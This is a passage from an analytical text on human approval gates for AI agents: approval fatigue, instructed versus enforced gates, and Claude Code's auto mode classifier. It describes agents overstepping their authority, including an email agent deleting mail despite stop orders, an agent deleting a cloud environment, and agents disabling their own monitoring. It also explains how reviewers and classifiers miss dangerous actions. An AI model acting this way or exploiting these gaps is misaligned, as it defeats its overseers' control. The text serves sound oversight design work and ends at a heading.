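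To fill in the second row, the harness has to run the script on a copy of the database and compare the deleted customers with the unpaid invoices. It should compare them again just before the real deletion, in case the data has changed since 14:05. If the test run fails, the row should show that the effect is unknown. This takes some work to build and about half a minute to read. That is reasonable before deleting 4,200 customers, but not before each of the harmless queries that led up to it.

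## Approval fatigue and how to measure it

A manager may read the day's first permission prompt closely but only glance at the fortieth, which has the same layout. This is called *approval fatigue*, though it can happen to people who aren't tired. Researchers studied the problem in control rooms, hospitals and web browsers long before anyone supervised an AI agent.

### Why people stop reading

Repetition alone can make people less likely to heed warnings. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 102 students who installed and ranked phone apps over three weeks. Each app came with a warning listing the permissions it requested. The researchers had told the students not to install any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and the students had passed a quiz on these. The students refused 87% of the forbidden apps at the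 start and 64% at the end. They saw fewer than five warnings per weekday, so the volume can't have worn them out. They still cared about the four permissions afterwards, rating their concern at 6 out of 7 on average.

The researchers attribute this to the brain building a model of anything it sees repeatedly and paying less attention to whatever matches. In a separate experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, they found that attention to warnings fell over a five-day week and recovered only partly between days. Permission prompts are especially vulnerable because their frame and buttons stay the same while the danger may lie in a few characters of a command. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people saw the same message in rapid succession and only 14% noticed immediately when its contents changed.

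People who get used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings, according to *The Fog of Warnings*, which describes two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. A manager who has clicked through 50 approval prompts for harmless queries may therefore pay less attention to the first prompt for a deletion.

Most permission prompts are false alarms, in that approving them does no harm. Hospitals have long had a similar problem with patient monitors. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive-care units for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A patient could set off an alarm for an abnormal heart rhythm by brushing their teeth. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 of these heart-rhythm alarms and judged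 88.8% of them false.

Drew and colleagues also describe a patient who died at another hospital after repeated alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silenced or ignored alarms. Users of coding agents do much the same when they switch off permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes this to sessions that would otherwise involve hundreds of prompts.

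People don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked past only 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always correct. They clicked past 33% of warnings about website security certificates in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. These were often false alarms caused by badly configured servers, which fits the idea that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings. But the gap between the two browsers suggests design matters too. For example, Firefox could remember a user's decision about a site, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit.

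Approval prompts also interrupt users' work. If a user refuses an action, the agent may stall and the user may have to explain what was wrong, whereas approval lets the work continue. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one regular AI user said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Another checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. That is a reasonable response to good work, but a user who has stopped checking can miss a mistake that the agent's earlier work gave no reason to expect.

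The problem also affects people whose whole job is to supervise. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about operators of automated industrial plants, cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An approval gate interrupts the reviewer and requires an answer, but that doesn't guarantee attention. Plants had similarly required operators to log readings, and Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, even though this takes more thought than clicking "Allow".

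### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click by reflex. They may well do so, but we can't tell from the approval rate alone, because the right rate depends on how many prompts are for harmful actions. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 3% were for harmful actions, and 99.9% if only one in 1,000 were. In the second case, a 97% approval rate would mean users were refusing too often.

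The approval rate depends on three things:

approval rate = 1 − *h* × *d* − (1 − *h*) × *f*

Here *h* is the share of prompts that are harmful, *d* is the share of harmful prompts that the reviewer refuses, and *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the reviewer refuses. Suppose two reviewers each answer 1,000 prompts, 10 of them harmful. The first refuses 9 harmful prompts and 21 harmless ones. The second refuses no harmful prompts and 30 harmless ones. Both have a 97% approval rate, but *d* is 0.9 for the first and 0 for the second.

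When harmful prompts are rare, *d* hardly affects the approval rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, refusing every harmful prompt instead of none lowers the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Refusing slightly more of the harmless prompts would have a bigger effect.

The simulated day in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* shows how much an approval rate depends on the share of actions that go beyond the task. People allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required and 40.3% of those that went beyond it. Because 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task, the overall approval rate was about 73%. If only 1% had done so and people had responded in the same way, the rate would have been about 94%.

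A rising approval rate is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the agent has improved or that its reviewers have stopped reading. Decision times add some information. Akhawe and Felt found that 47% of Chrome users who clicked past a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, which leaves little time to think. But a reviewer who recognises a safe command can also answer quickly.

Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since fatigue, habit or time pressure can also produce them. If a harness offers an allow rule after ten approvals in a row, a few minutes of inattention may lead to a permanent permission.

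### The trial with 1,053 testers

Measuring *d* requires knowing which prompts are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect because only the text had changed.

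Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 12% to 16%. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but the trial doesn't rule out other causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If the command could appear late only in sessions with many prompts, the late group may have included more people who work fast and click quickly.

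Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the command, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving from other software, and others may have misunderstood the command or felt safe in a test environment. Their own projects weren't at stake, and they were paid to complete the study.

Earlier research on browser warnings suggests that such conditions can matter a lot. Akhawe and Felt describe a study of a banking site in which 53% of all participants clicked past a warning, but only 36% of those who used their own passwords did. In another study, more than 40% said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. Developers working on their own projects might therefore refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

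Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the trial when it made its own automatic check the default, and reported that the check blocked far more of the same commands. The count of 143 could still be right, but the company chose the commands, the setting and the comparison, and its announcement doesn't list the commands.

People refused a far larger share in two other experiments, about 60% of the actions that went too far in the simulated day and 45% of the harmful requests that Hossain and colleagues showed with a bare prompt. But in both, more than a third of the requests were bad, which gave people many more reasons to be suspicious than ordinary work does. A team therefore can't assume that *d* from a published study applies to its own gate.

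### How asking more often can let more danger through

Emre Turan's model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* puts numbers on how extra prompts wear down a reviewer. The simulated reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of refusing a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of the current review and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to and including review *C*, so reliability is 1. It then falls by 0.02 with each review until it reaches 0.2, where it stays. With *C* = 25, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 at review 50 and 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.2 at review 65.

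Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the harness sends the actions with the highest estimated risk to the reviewer. The next table uses Turan's formula with *C* = 25. The numbers of dangerous actions the harness finds are invented, and the calculation assumes these actions are spread evenly among the reviews.

| Actions reviewed | Dangerous actions among them | Average reliability | Dangerous actions that run without review | Dangerous actions the reviewer approves | Total that get through |
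|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 8 | 1.00 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 70 | 10 | 0.71 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.56 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Reviewing 40 actions is safest here. With fewer reviews, more of the dangerous actions run unreviewed. Increasing the number of reviews from 70 to 100 adds only harmless actions, but the number of dangerous actions that get through rises from 2.9 to 4.4 because the reviewer is less reliable on average.

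Asking for approval less often helps only if the harness is good at choosing which actions need review. If it picked the 40 actions at random, they would include about four of the ten dangerous ones. The other six would run without review, and about 6.2 dangerous actions would get through in total, more than if it asked about every action.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding actions, most of them deliberately difficult, which a language model or fixed rules had scored for risk. With *C* = 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% at the best setting, which sent 64% of the actions for review. With *C* = 50, the figures were 39% and 22%. These rates are high partly because the risk scores were poor at separating dangerous actions from safe ones in these difficult cases.

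An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a cautious harness sent 88% of routine actions for review, and the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A more selective harness sent 26% for review, and the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Turan assumed the shape of the reliability curve and did not measure it in people. The result that asking about everything is worse follows directly from this assumption. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, as the testers did, and can recover during breaks, which the formula leaves out.

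The safety gained from fewer prompts depends on how well reviewers perform at the start. Suppose they refuse 17% of dangerous actions during their first 50 reviews and 5% after that, roughly as in Anthropic's trial. If they review all 100 actions in the earlier example, about 8.9 of the 10 dangerous ones get through. If they review only the 40 riskiest, about 8.5 do. Fewer prompts would save a lot of time but add little safety, because even fresh reviewers approve most dangerous actions.

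Fewer prompts may not lead to better decisions. In the simulated day, a language model dealt with eight harmless actions for one group, so people in it answered 10 prompts instead of 18. They approved 46.1% of the actions that went too far, slightly more than the group that answered every prompt. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause fatigue. People may also have trusted the model to remove anything bad, though the experiment didn't test this.

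### Losing the ability to judge

A night's sleep restores some attention, but not a skill that someone has stopped practising. Mitchell and colleagues sum up this slower loss of skill as "oversight degrades the overseer".

Bainbridge explained how this happens in industrial plants. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results. An operator who only monitors rarely does either. When the automation fails, the operator has to take over a process that is already behaving strangely, with rusty skills. Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have.

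A programmer who approves an agent's database commands for a year could lose skills in a similar way. At first, the programmer spots a bad command because they have written hundreds. After a year, they may still know the rules but take longer to notice what is wrong. A new colleague who has only approved commands may never learn to spot the bad ones. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* already felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

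Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation, studies that link AI use to weaker critical thinking, accounts from developers who struggle to stay engaged, and initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence makes the concern plausible, but writing an essay with AI is quite different from approving tool calls, and people's reports of their own decline can be wrong. Better evidence would come from a study that tested the same reviewers over several months and compared them with people who still did the work themselves.

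The claim also combines two possible causes of skill loss, letting an agent write the code and approving its actions. A programmer who lets an agent write all the code loses practice with or without an approval gate. Removing the gate wouldn't restore the skill, and a gate that made the programmer work something out might help preserve it. The stronger claim, that approving actions itself causes the damage, has less support.

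Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that search engine users evaluate results, whereas agent users must authorise actions while a plan is under way. They add that agents may improve too quickly for people to adjust. This is a reason not to rely on people adapting, but it doesn't show that they can't.

### Friction, rotation and practice

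As one remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate friction, a step that makes the reviewer think before approving. For example, before seeing the agent's number, the manager could write down how many customers they expect to delete. If the manager writes 3,000 and the prompt shows 4,200, they have a reason to investigate. The prompt could also include a question about which assumption the approval depends on.

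Requiring extra clicks is a poor way to make people consider what they're approving. Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome's malware and phishing warnings, which took two clicks to bypass, didn't have lower click-through rates than Firefox's, which took one. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks past a certificate warning, 84% also made the third. Typing "delete" into a box could become just as automatic. A question about the particular action is harder to answer by habit, but it takes longer, so it only makes sense for a few serious actions.

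Changing how a prompt looks can slow the decline. In Vance and colleagues' field experiment, students whose warnings kept changing their look refused 76% of the forbidden apps after three weeks, while students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%. Both groups started at 87%. The changing warnings used colours, symbols and animations, which might irritate someone who sees dozens of prompts a day. *The Fog of Warnings* supports a more selective approach, in which serious warnings look or work differently from routine notifications. For instance, a deletion could open a full page, while a request to run tests stays in a small box.

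Rotation, breaks and shared shifts can limit how long one person reviews. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. A break may restore a reviewer's attention, but whoever takes over needs time to understand the work. Bainbridge noted that operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over halfway through a database migration could miss a problem that the previous reviewer would have recognised.

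Training is the main remedy for lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI and learn to notice when their attention is slipping. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. For example, a database engineer could write one migration a month by hand and practise restoring a backup. Bainbridge also observed that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people rarely get to intervene.

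All of these remedies take time, so reviewers who are rewarded for finishing more work have a reason to skip them. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also want organisations to drop targets that discourage scrutiny and to avoid using reviewers who benefit from an approval. They acknowledge initial evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance on AI. They haven't tested the full set of remedies, so a team that adopts some of them should measure whether its reviewers catch more problems.

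### Testing a gate with planted proposals

A team can measure *d* for its own gate by showing reviewers proposals that look dangerous but can't do harm. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors "canaries". For example, the manager's agent sends a request to count customers by country. The harness holds that request and shows the manager a prompt to approve deleting every customer who ordered this month. Whatever the manager answers, the database doesn't change. The harness then displays a notice that the prompt was a test, followed by the real request.

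A useful test needs some care:

- **Choose clear dangers.** Several people who know the system should agree that a reviewer ought to refuse the proposal. Opinions can differ widely. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers, the pragmatic one rated 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one only 45.
- **Separate the test from real execution.** The harness should change only what the reviewer sees and discard the answer, including a click on "always allow". The agent shouldn't get a rejection message for something it never proposed.
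- **Vary the timing at random.** Tests should appear both early and late in sessions, and the harness should record how many prompts came before each one. Otherwise the team can't tell whether scrutiny declines.
- **Include harmless comparisons.** Some planted proposals should look unusual but be safe to approve. A reviewer who refuses these as well is rejecting anything unfamiliar.
- **Ask why.** A reviewer may refuse a dangerous proposal because of its wording and never notice the danger.

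The results should include a confidence interval. If reviewers refuse 10 of 20 planted dangers, the estimate of *d* is 50%, but the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 73%. If a person answers 50 prompts a day and one in 200 is a test, collecting 20 results takes 80 working days. A small team will therefore learn more from combining its reviewers' results than from scoring each reviewer separately. It can compare two prompt designs, but may need hundreds of tests to detect a modest difference.

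Testing more often gives faster results but changes what the team is measuring. Reviewers who see a planted danger every day will probably read more carefully than those who see a real one once a year. The extra care may be welcome, but the measured *d* will then be higher than it would be at a gate without tests. Reviewers may also learn what the tests look like and search for those signs, missing other dangers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any such measure can become less useful once people start working towards it.

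Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. A planted deletion could similarly make the manager think the agent is much worse than it is. Telling the manager immediately that it was a test should reduce this problem, but the manager may then mistake a later, real dangerous request for a test. Refusing that request would still prevent the action, but nobody would investigate why the agent proposed it.

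The tests also involve deceiving people at work. Vance and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, but a company may have no such review. The company should at least tell reviewers in advance that tests will happen, without saying when, and explain each one immediately afterwards, because someone who thinks they have just deleted the customer database could be badly shaken. No test should appear during a real emergency, when even a short delay could cause harm.

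Mitchell and colleagues also point out that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. If missed tests affect reviewers' pay, their safest response is to refuse anything doubtful, which raises *d* without improving judgement. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a rotation or more training. If many reviewers miss the same test, the team should first check whether the prompt showed the danger clearly.

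Planting obvious deletions is easy, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers miss a harmful plan that looks good. To test whether reviewers catch the conversion rule that strips zeros from account numbers, the team would have to put it into an otherwise sensible plan and give an engineer time to review it. Each test could take an hour of skilled work, and the team can plant only the kinds of fault it has thought of.

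## When agents act without the approval they were told to wait for

Planting a dangerous proposal tests whether a reviewer would refuse it, but an agent may act without showing the reviewer any proposal. An *enforced gate* prevents this because the harness holds the action until a person approves it. An *instructed gate*, such as "ask me before you delete anything", works only as long as the model has the instruction in its context and follows it.

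An enforced gate and an instructed gate can look identical for weeks, since in both cases the agent describes a deletion and waits. But if the model issues the delete command without asking, an enforced gate still pauses the command, while an instructed gate lets it run.

The share of dangerous actions that an instructed gate stops, *g*, depends on the same model that proposes them. A model that mistakes a risky deletion for routine work is unlikely to request approval for it.

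### The email agent that didn't wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. For weeks it had worked well on a small test inbox. She then told it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts that Willison (2026) reproduces.

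The agent started deleting emails. Yue's screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and by 6:03 she had sent two more orders to stop. The agent kept issuing commands during this time. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and ended its processes.

Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The lower figure fits the screenshot better, because a note on one of the commands excluded recent emails and those on a keep list.

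Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, the replacement of older messages with a summary, and that her instruction was lost as a result. This is plausible, but she wasn't sure it was the only cause. She had previously deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) adds that when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. That is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just restated the rule.

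Whatever the cause, nothing outside the model was in place to block the deletions. Yue's messages telling it to stop also depended on the model obeying them, whereas ending the processes worked without its cooperation. Afterwards the agent apologised and saved a "hard rule" to its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting, but this was another instructed gate. Since Yue only wanted suggestions, read-only access to her email would have prevented the deletions without any permission prompts.

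Yue believed that only the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. If so, the weeks of testing couldn't have revealed the problem. A trial of an instructed gate should therefore use as much data as the real job and run for as long.

### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a similar story in which an agent deletes only promotional emails. The user loses nothing important, so a test for harm would count the run as safe, even though the user never authorised the deletions. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, wanted to measure how often agents exceed their authority, whether or not harm follows.

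Researchers collected 44 documented cases and wrote an "authorization contract" for each, listing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions the user did not authorize. In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but exceeds its authority if it posts on the forum from the user's account.

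The researchers varied these cases to produce 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare. Each task put pressure on the agent, such as a vague instruction, a shortcut or a malicious message. The test environment didn't block unauthorised actions, but there was always an authorised way to finish the task. A simulated user answered questions and refused unauthorised proposals, but never warned the agent unprompted.

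The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. A separate model judged the records and agreed with a human judge on 97 of 100 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs.

| Model | Exceeded authority | With low reasoning effort | With high reasoning effort | Completed the task | Asked the user before completing it |
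|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% | 8.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% | 30.0% |

More reasoning made GPT-5.6 Sol overstep less but Claude Sonnet 5 overstep more, so designers can't assume it will make a model respect limits better. The harness also mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 19% in the third.

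In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than with a malicious message (17.6%). Defences against attackers would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

Agents that asked the user something before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This doesn't show that asking prevented overstepping, since agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to see. In 68% of the overstepping runs that included a question, the agent asked only after its first unauthorised action.

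The researchers built the tasks around situations known to cause trouble, so the 19.2% figure isn't an estimate for everyday use. The agents also had to infer what they were allowed to do, so the study is better evidence of how agents judge their authority than of whether they obey an explicit order to wait. Each run was limited to five minutes and 35 turns, much shorter than the jobs people now leave agents to do overnight.

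Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in each of the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. At least one of the three runs overstepped in 24.3% of cases. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47%, so the failures seem to cluster in particular tasks. For a team testing its own agent, a task that causes one failure is therefore worth running again.

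### Why long tasks strain an instructed gate

Experiments have shown that compaction can remove a rule and that models then break it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then asked them to do something the rule prohibited. No model broke a rule while the rule's full text was in view, but after compaction shortened the context to a summary, they broke one in 30% of runs. In a check on five of the models, they never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 38% of those it had dropped. Most of the summaries were very short, but with a limit of 300 words, the violation rate was only 7%.

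Compaction weakened company-specific rules far more than general safety norms, which models often follow without being told. It raised violations of one of Chen's rules, a $100 limit on purchases, by 43 percentage points. An order to wait for approval is probably also vulnerable, because without it, deleting an old email would normally be reasonable.

The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the harness kept unchanged. When the same rule was a user's instruction, as in Yue's case, violations rose by 50 points. Putting the rule back after each compaction reduced violations to zero in the main experiment. This improvement is easy to make, but the gate still depends on the model following the rule.

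Models may also follow a rule less reliably while its text is still in their context, though the evidence for this is thinner. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models rules about what to include and what to avoid. In the most striking case, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, yet the model always included a required incident number. By analogy, the manager's agent might still end every message with the requested status line after it has stopped obeying the ban on deletions. But Gamage tested only formatting rules, and compliance hardly declined for one of the four models with detailed results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long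 runs, and that training them to remember helped.

Experiments also show that agents do more than the user wants when a request doesn't state its limits. In one case described in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three of four agents asked to tidy a folder deleted a backup containing the only copy of some credentials. In a paired test, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the request didn't state its scope, and in none when it did. A clear written limit can therefore help a lot while it is in the model's context. A second benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overstepping in 19.51% of harmless coding tasks, but it was designed to provoke this behaviour.

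Agents may overstep because they read a broad request as permission, but they might not consider permission at all. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents treated routine coding instructions as permission they did not have, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The idea that training rewards finishing is still a conjecture. If a developer scores practice runs only by whether the agent completes the task, an agent that stops to ask may score nothing, while one that oversteps gets full marks. An OpenAI technical report quoted by Reece (2026) says that agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and that this was a key driver of their misbehaviour. But that doesn't show which part of their training made them so persistent. Zhang and colleagues found no link between how often a combination of model and harness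 completed tasks and how often it overstepped, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the idea.

Long tasks would be a problem even without any of these causes, because they give the model more occasions to act without asking for approval. Suppose the model fails to ask on 0.5% of occasions, independently each time. A task with 10 such occasions has about a 5% chance of at least one unapproved action, and a task with 100 has about a 39% chance.

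### What would happen if the model ignored the gate?

A designer can ask this question about each gate in turn. For the manager's agent, the answers might be:

| Gate or limit | If the model ignored it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask me before deleting" in the request | The records are deleted | Instructed |
| The same sentence in the agent's memory file | The records are deleted | Instructed |
| A harness rule that requires a prompt before the delete tool runs | The harness pauses and asks the manager | Enforced |
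| A database login that can only read | The database refuses the command | Enforced, with no option to approve |
| "Stop if more than 4,200 customers match" in the plan | The deletion continues, unless the harness counts the rows | Instructed, unless the harness checks it |
| "Stop" typed into the chat | The agent keeps working | Instructed |
| A button that ends the agent's process | The agent stops | Enforced, but only if somebody presses it in time |

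A designer can test whether the harness enforces an approval gate before a model misbehaves. On a copy of the system, a short script can take the model's place and send a delete call straight to the harness. If the call runs without a request for approval, the gate exists only in the model's instructions.

The designer should repeat the test for every tool that can reach the same data. A guide from the University of Vermont explains that Claude Code can reach files through its built-in file tools or shell commands, and that a control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other. Anthropic also warns that a rule based on a shell command's text isn't a security boundary, and recommends a sandbox when limits on file and network access must hold.

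Instructed gates are still useful for problems that code can't recognise, such as doubt about what "old" means. The manager can ask the agent to raise these problems, and if it doesn't, the enforced gate holds the deletion for approval.

### When the person has already granted access

An enforced gate can also fail if someone has already given the agent broad access. In December 2025, an outage affected an Amazon cloud service that shows customers their spending. According to TechTarget, the *Financial Times* cited an anonymous source who said that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

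Amazon disputed parts of the report and blamed user error. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has an interest in blaming the settings rather than its product. But if its account is right, the default approval gate gave little protection once the engineer's permissions were too broad.

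Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. This adds a human decision before anyone gets access, so a reviewer can ask whether the task needs it.

A valid permission can still allow more than the user wants for the current task. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

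The designer should therefore run the script with the login, settings and allow rules that the agent will use. The delete call might pause under the default settings but run immediately under the manager's.

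## Replacing the human reviewer with an automatic check

When a harness holds a delete command for approval, an automatic check can approve or reject it in place of a person. Anthropic's version in Claude Code is called *auto mode*, and OpenAI's in Codex is called *Auto-review*.

### How auto mode decides on a tool call

Suppose the manager's agent is in auto mode and wants to run `python3 cleanup.py --apply`. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness goes through these steps:

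1. It applies the user's stored rules, which can deny the call, force a prompt or allow it. Auto mode sets aside broad allow rules, because they would let almost any command skip the check.
2. If no rule settles the call, the harness allows actions that only read and edits to files in the project folder. Some protected files, such as the agent's own settings, are exceptions.
3. Almost everything else goes to the *classifier*, a second model that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.
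4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and either tries something safer or asks the user.

The manager's script reaches the third step. If the agent wrote the script, the classifier has instructions to judge what the script does as well as the command that starts it. It also compares the action with what the user asked for. Anthropic designed it to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up old customer records" shouldn't authorise deleting 4,200 customers. The manager can clear most blocks with a message that names the exact action, and the approval normally covers that action once. No message clears a block on sending private data or secrets outside, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

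After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness pauses auto mode and brings back permission prompts. The pause limits how long an agent can keep looking for a way around a refusal. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. If nobody is there to answer, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work.

By default, a few deletions, such as erasing the user's entire home folder, don't go to the classifier. In a terminal, the harness shows the user a prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers.

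The classifier also blocks actions that conflict with an instruction such as "wait until I review before deploying", so a second model partly enforces a gate set by instruction. But the classifier reads the instruction from the conversation each time, so compacting the conversation can remove it for both the agent and the classifier. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

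### What the classifier sees and misses

Anthropic described the classifier's design in March 2026. The model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that leans towards blocking. It reasons through the case only if this first answer flags the action. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick answer alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, adding the second stage raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic has changed the system since.

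In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the shared copy of the code, which the request didn't mention.

At the March rates, if the classifier checked 10,000 harmless tool calls and 10 dangerous ones, it would block 40 of the harmless calls and about eight of the dangerous ones. About five in six blocked calls would therefore be harmless.

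The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. Claude Code's own requests to the classifier also leave out the results of tool calls, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. However, without those results, the classifier can miss a harmful command. A query may have shown the manager's agent that 310 of the 4,200 customers have unpaid invoices, but the classifier doesn't receive that result. Even if the manager has told the agent to leave those customers alone, the classifier may not have enough information to detect that the command deletes them.

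### From a preview to the default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview on the Team plan and recommended using it in isolated environments. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. People who had already chosen another default could keep it. Auto mode remained optional at first for large organisations and for developers who use Claude through a cloud provider.

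According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Unattended runs still start with manual approval, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change extends auto mode to many people who don't write code. Anthropic's guide to its browser extension lists three choices: approve each action manually, let the automatic check decide, or skip all approvals. The automatic check is the default in the extension's Cowork side panel, although Anthropic still requires a person to approve every action on some websites.

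Vonk (2026) had chosen to switch to auto mode in June, but in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* he points out that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. They may not know that a model now makes approval decisions, or which ones it still leaves to them.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

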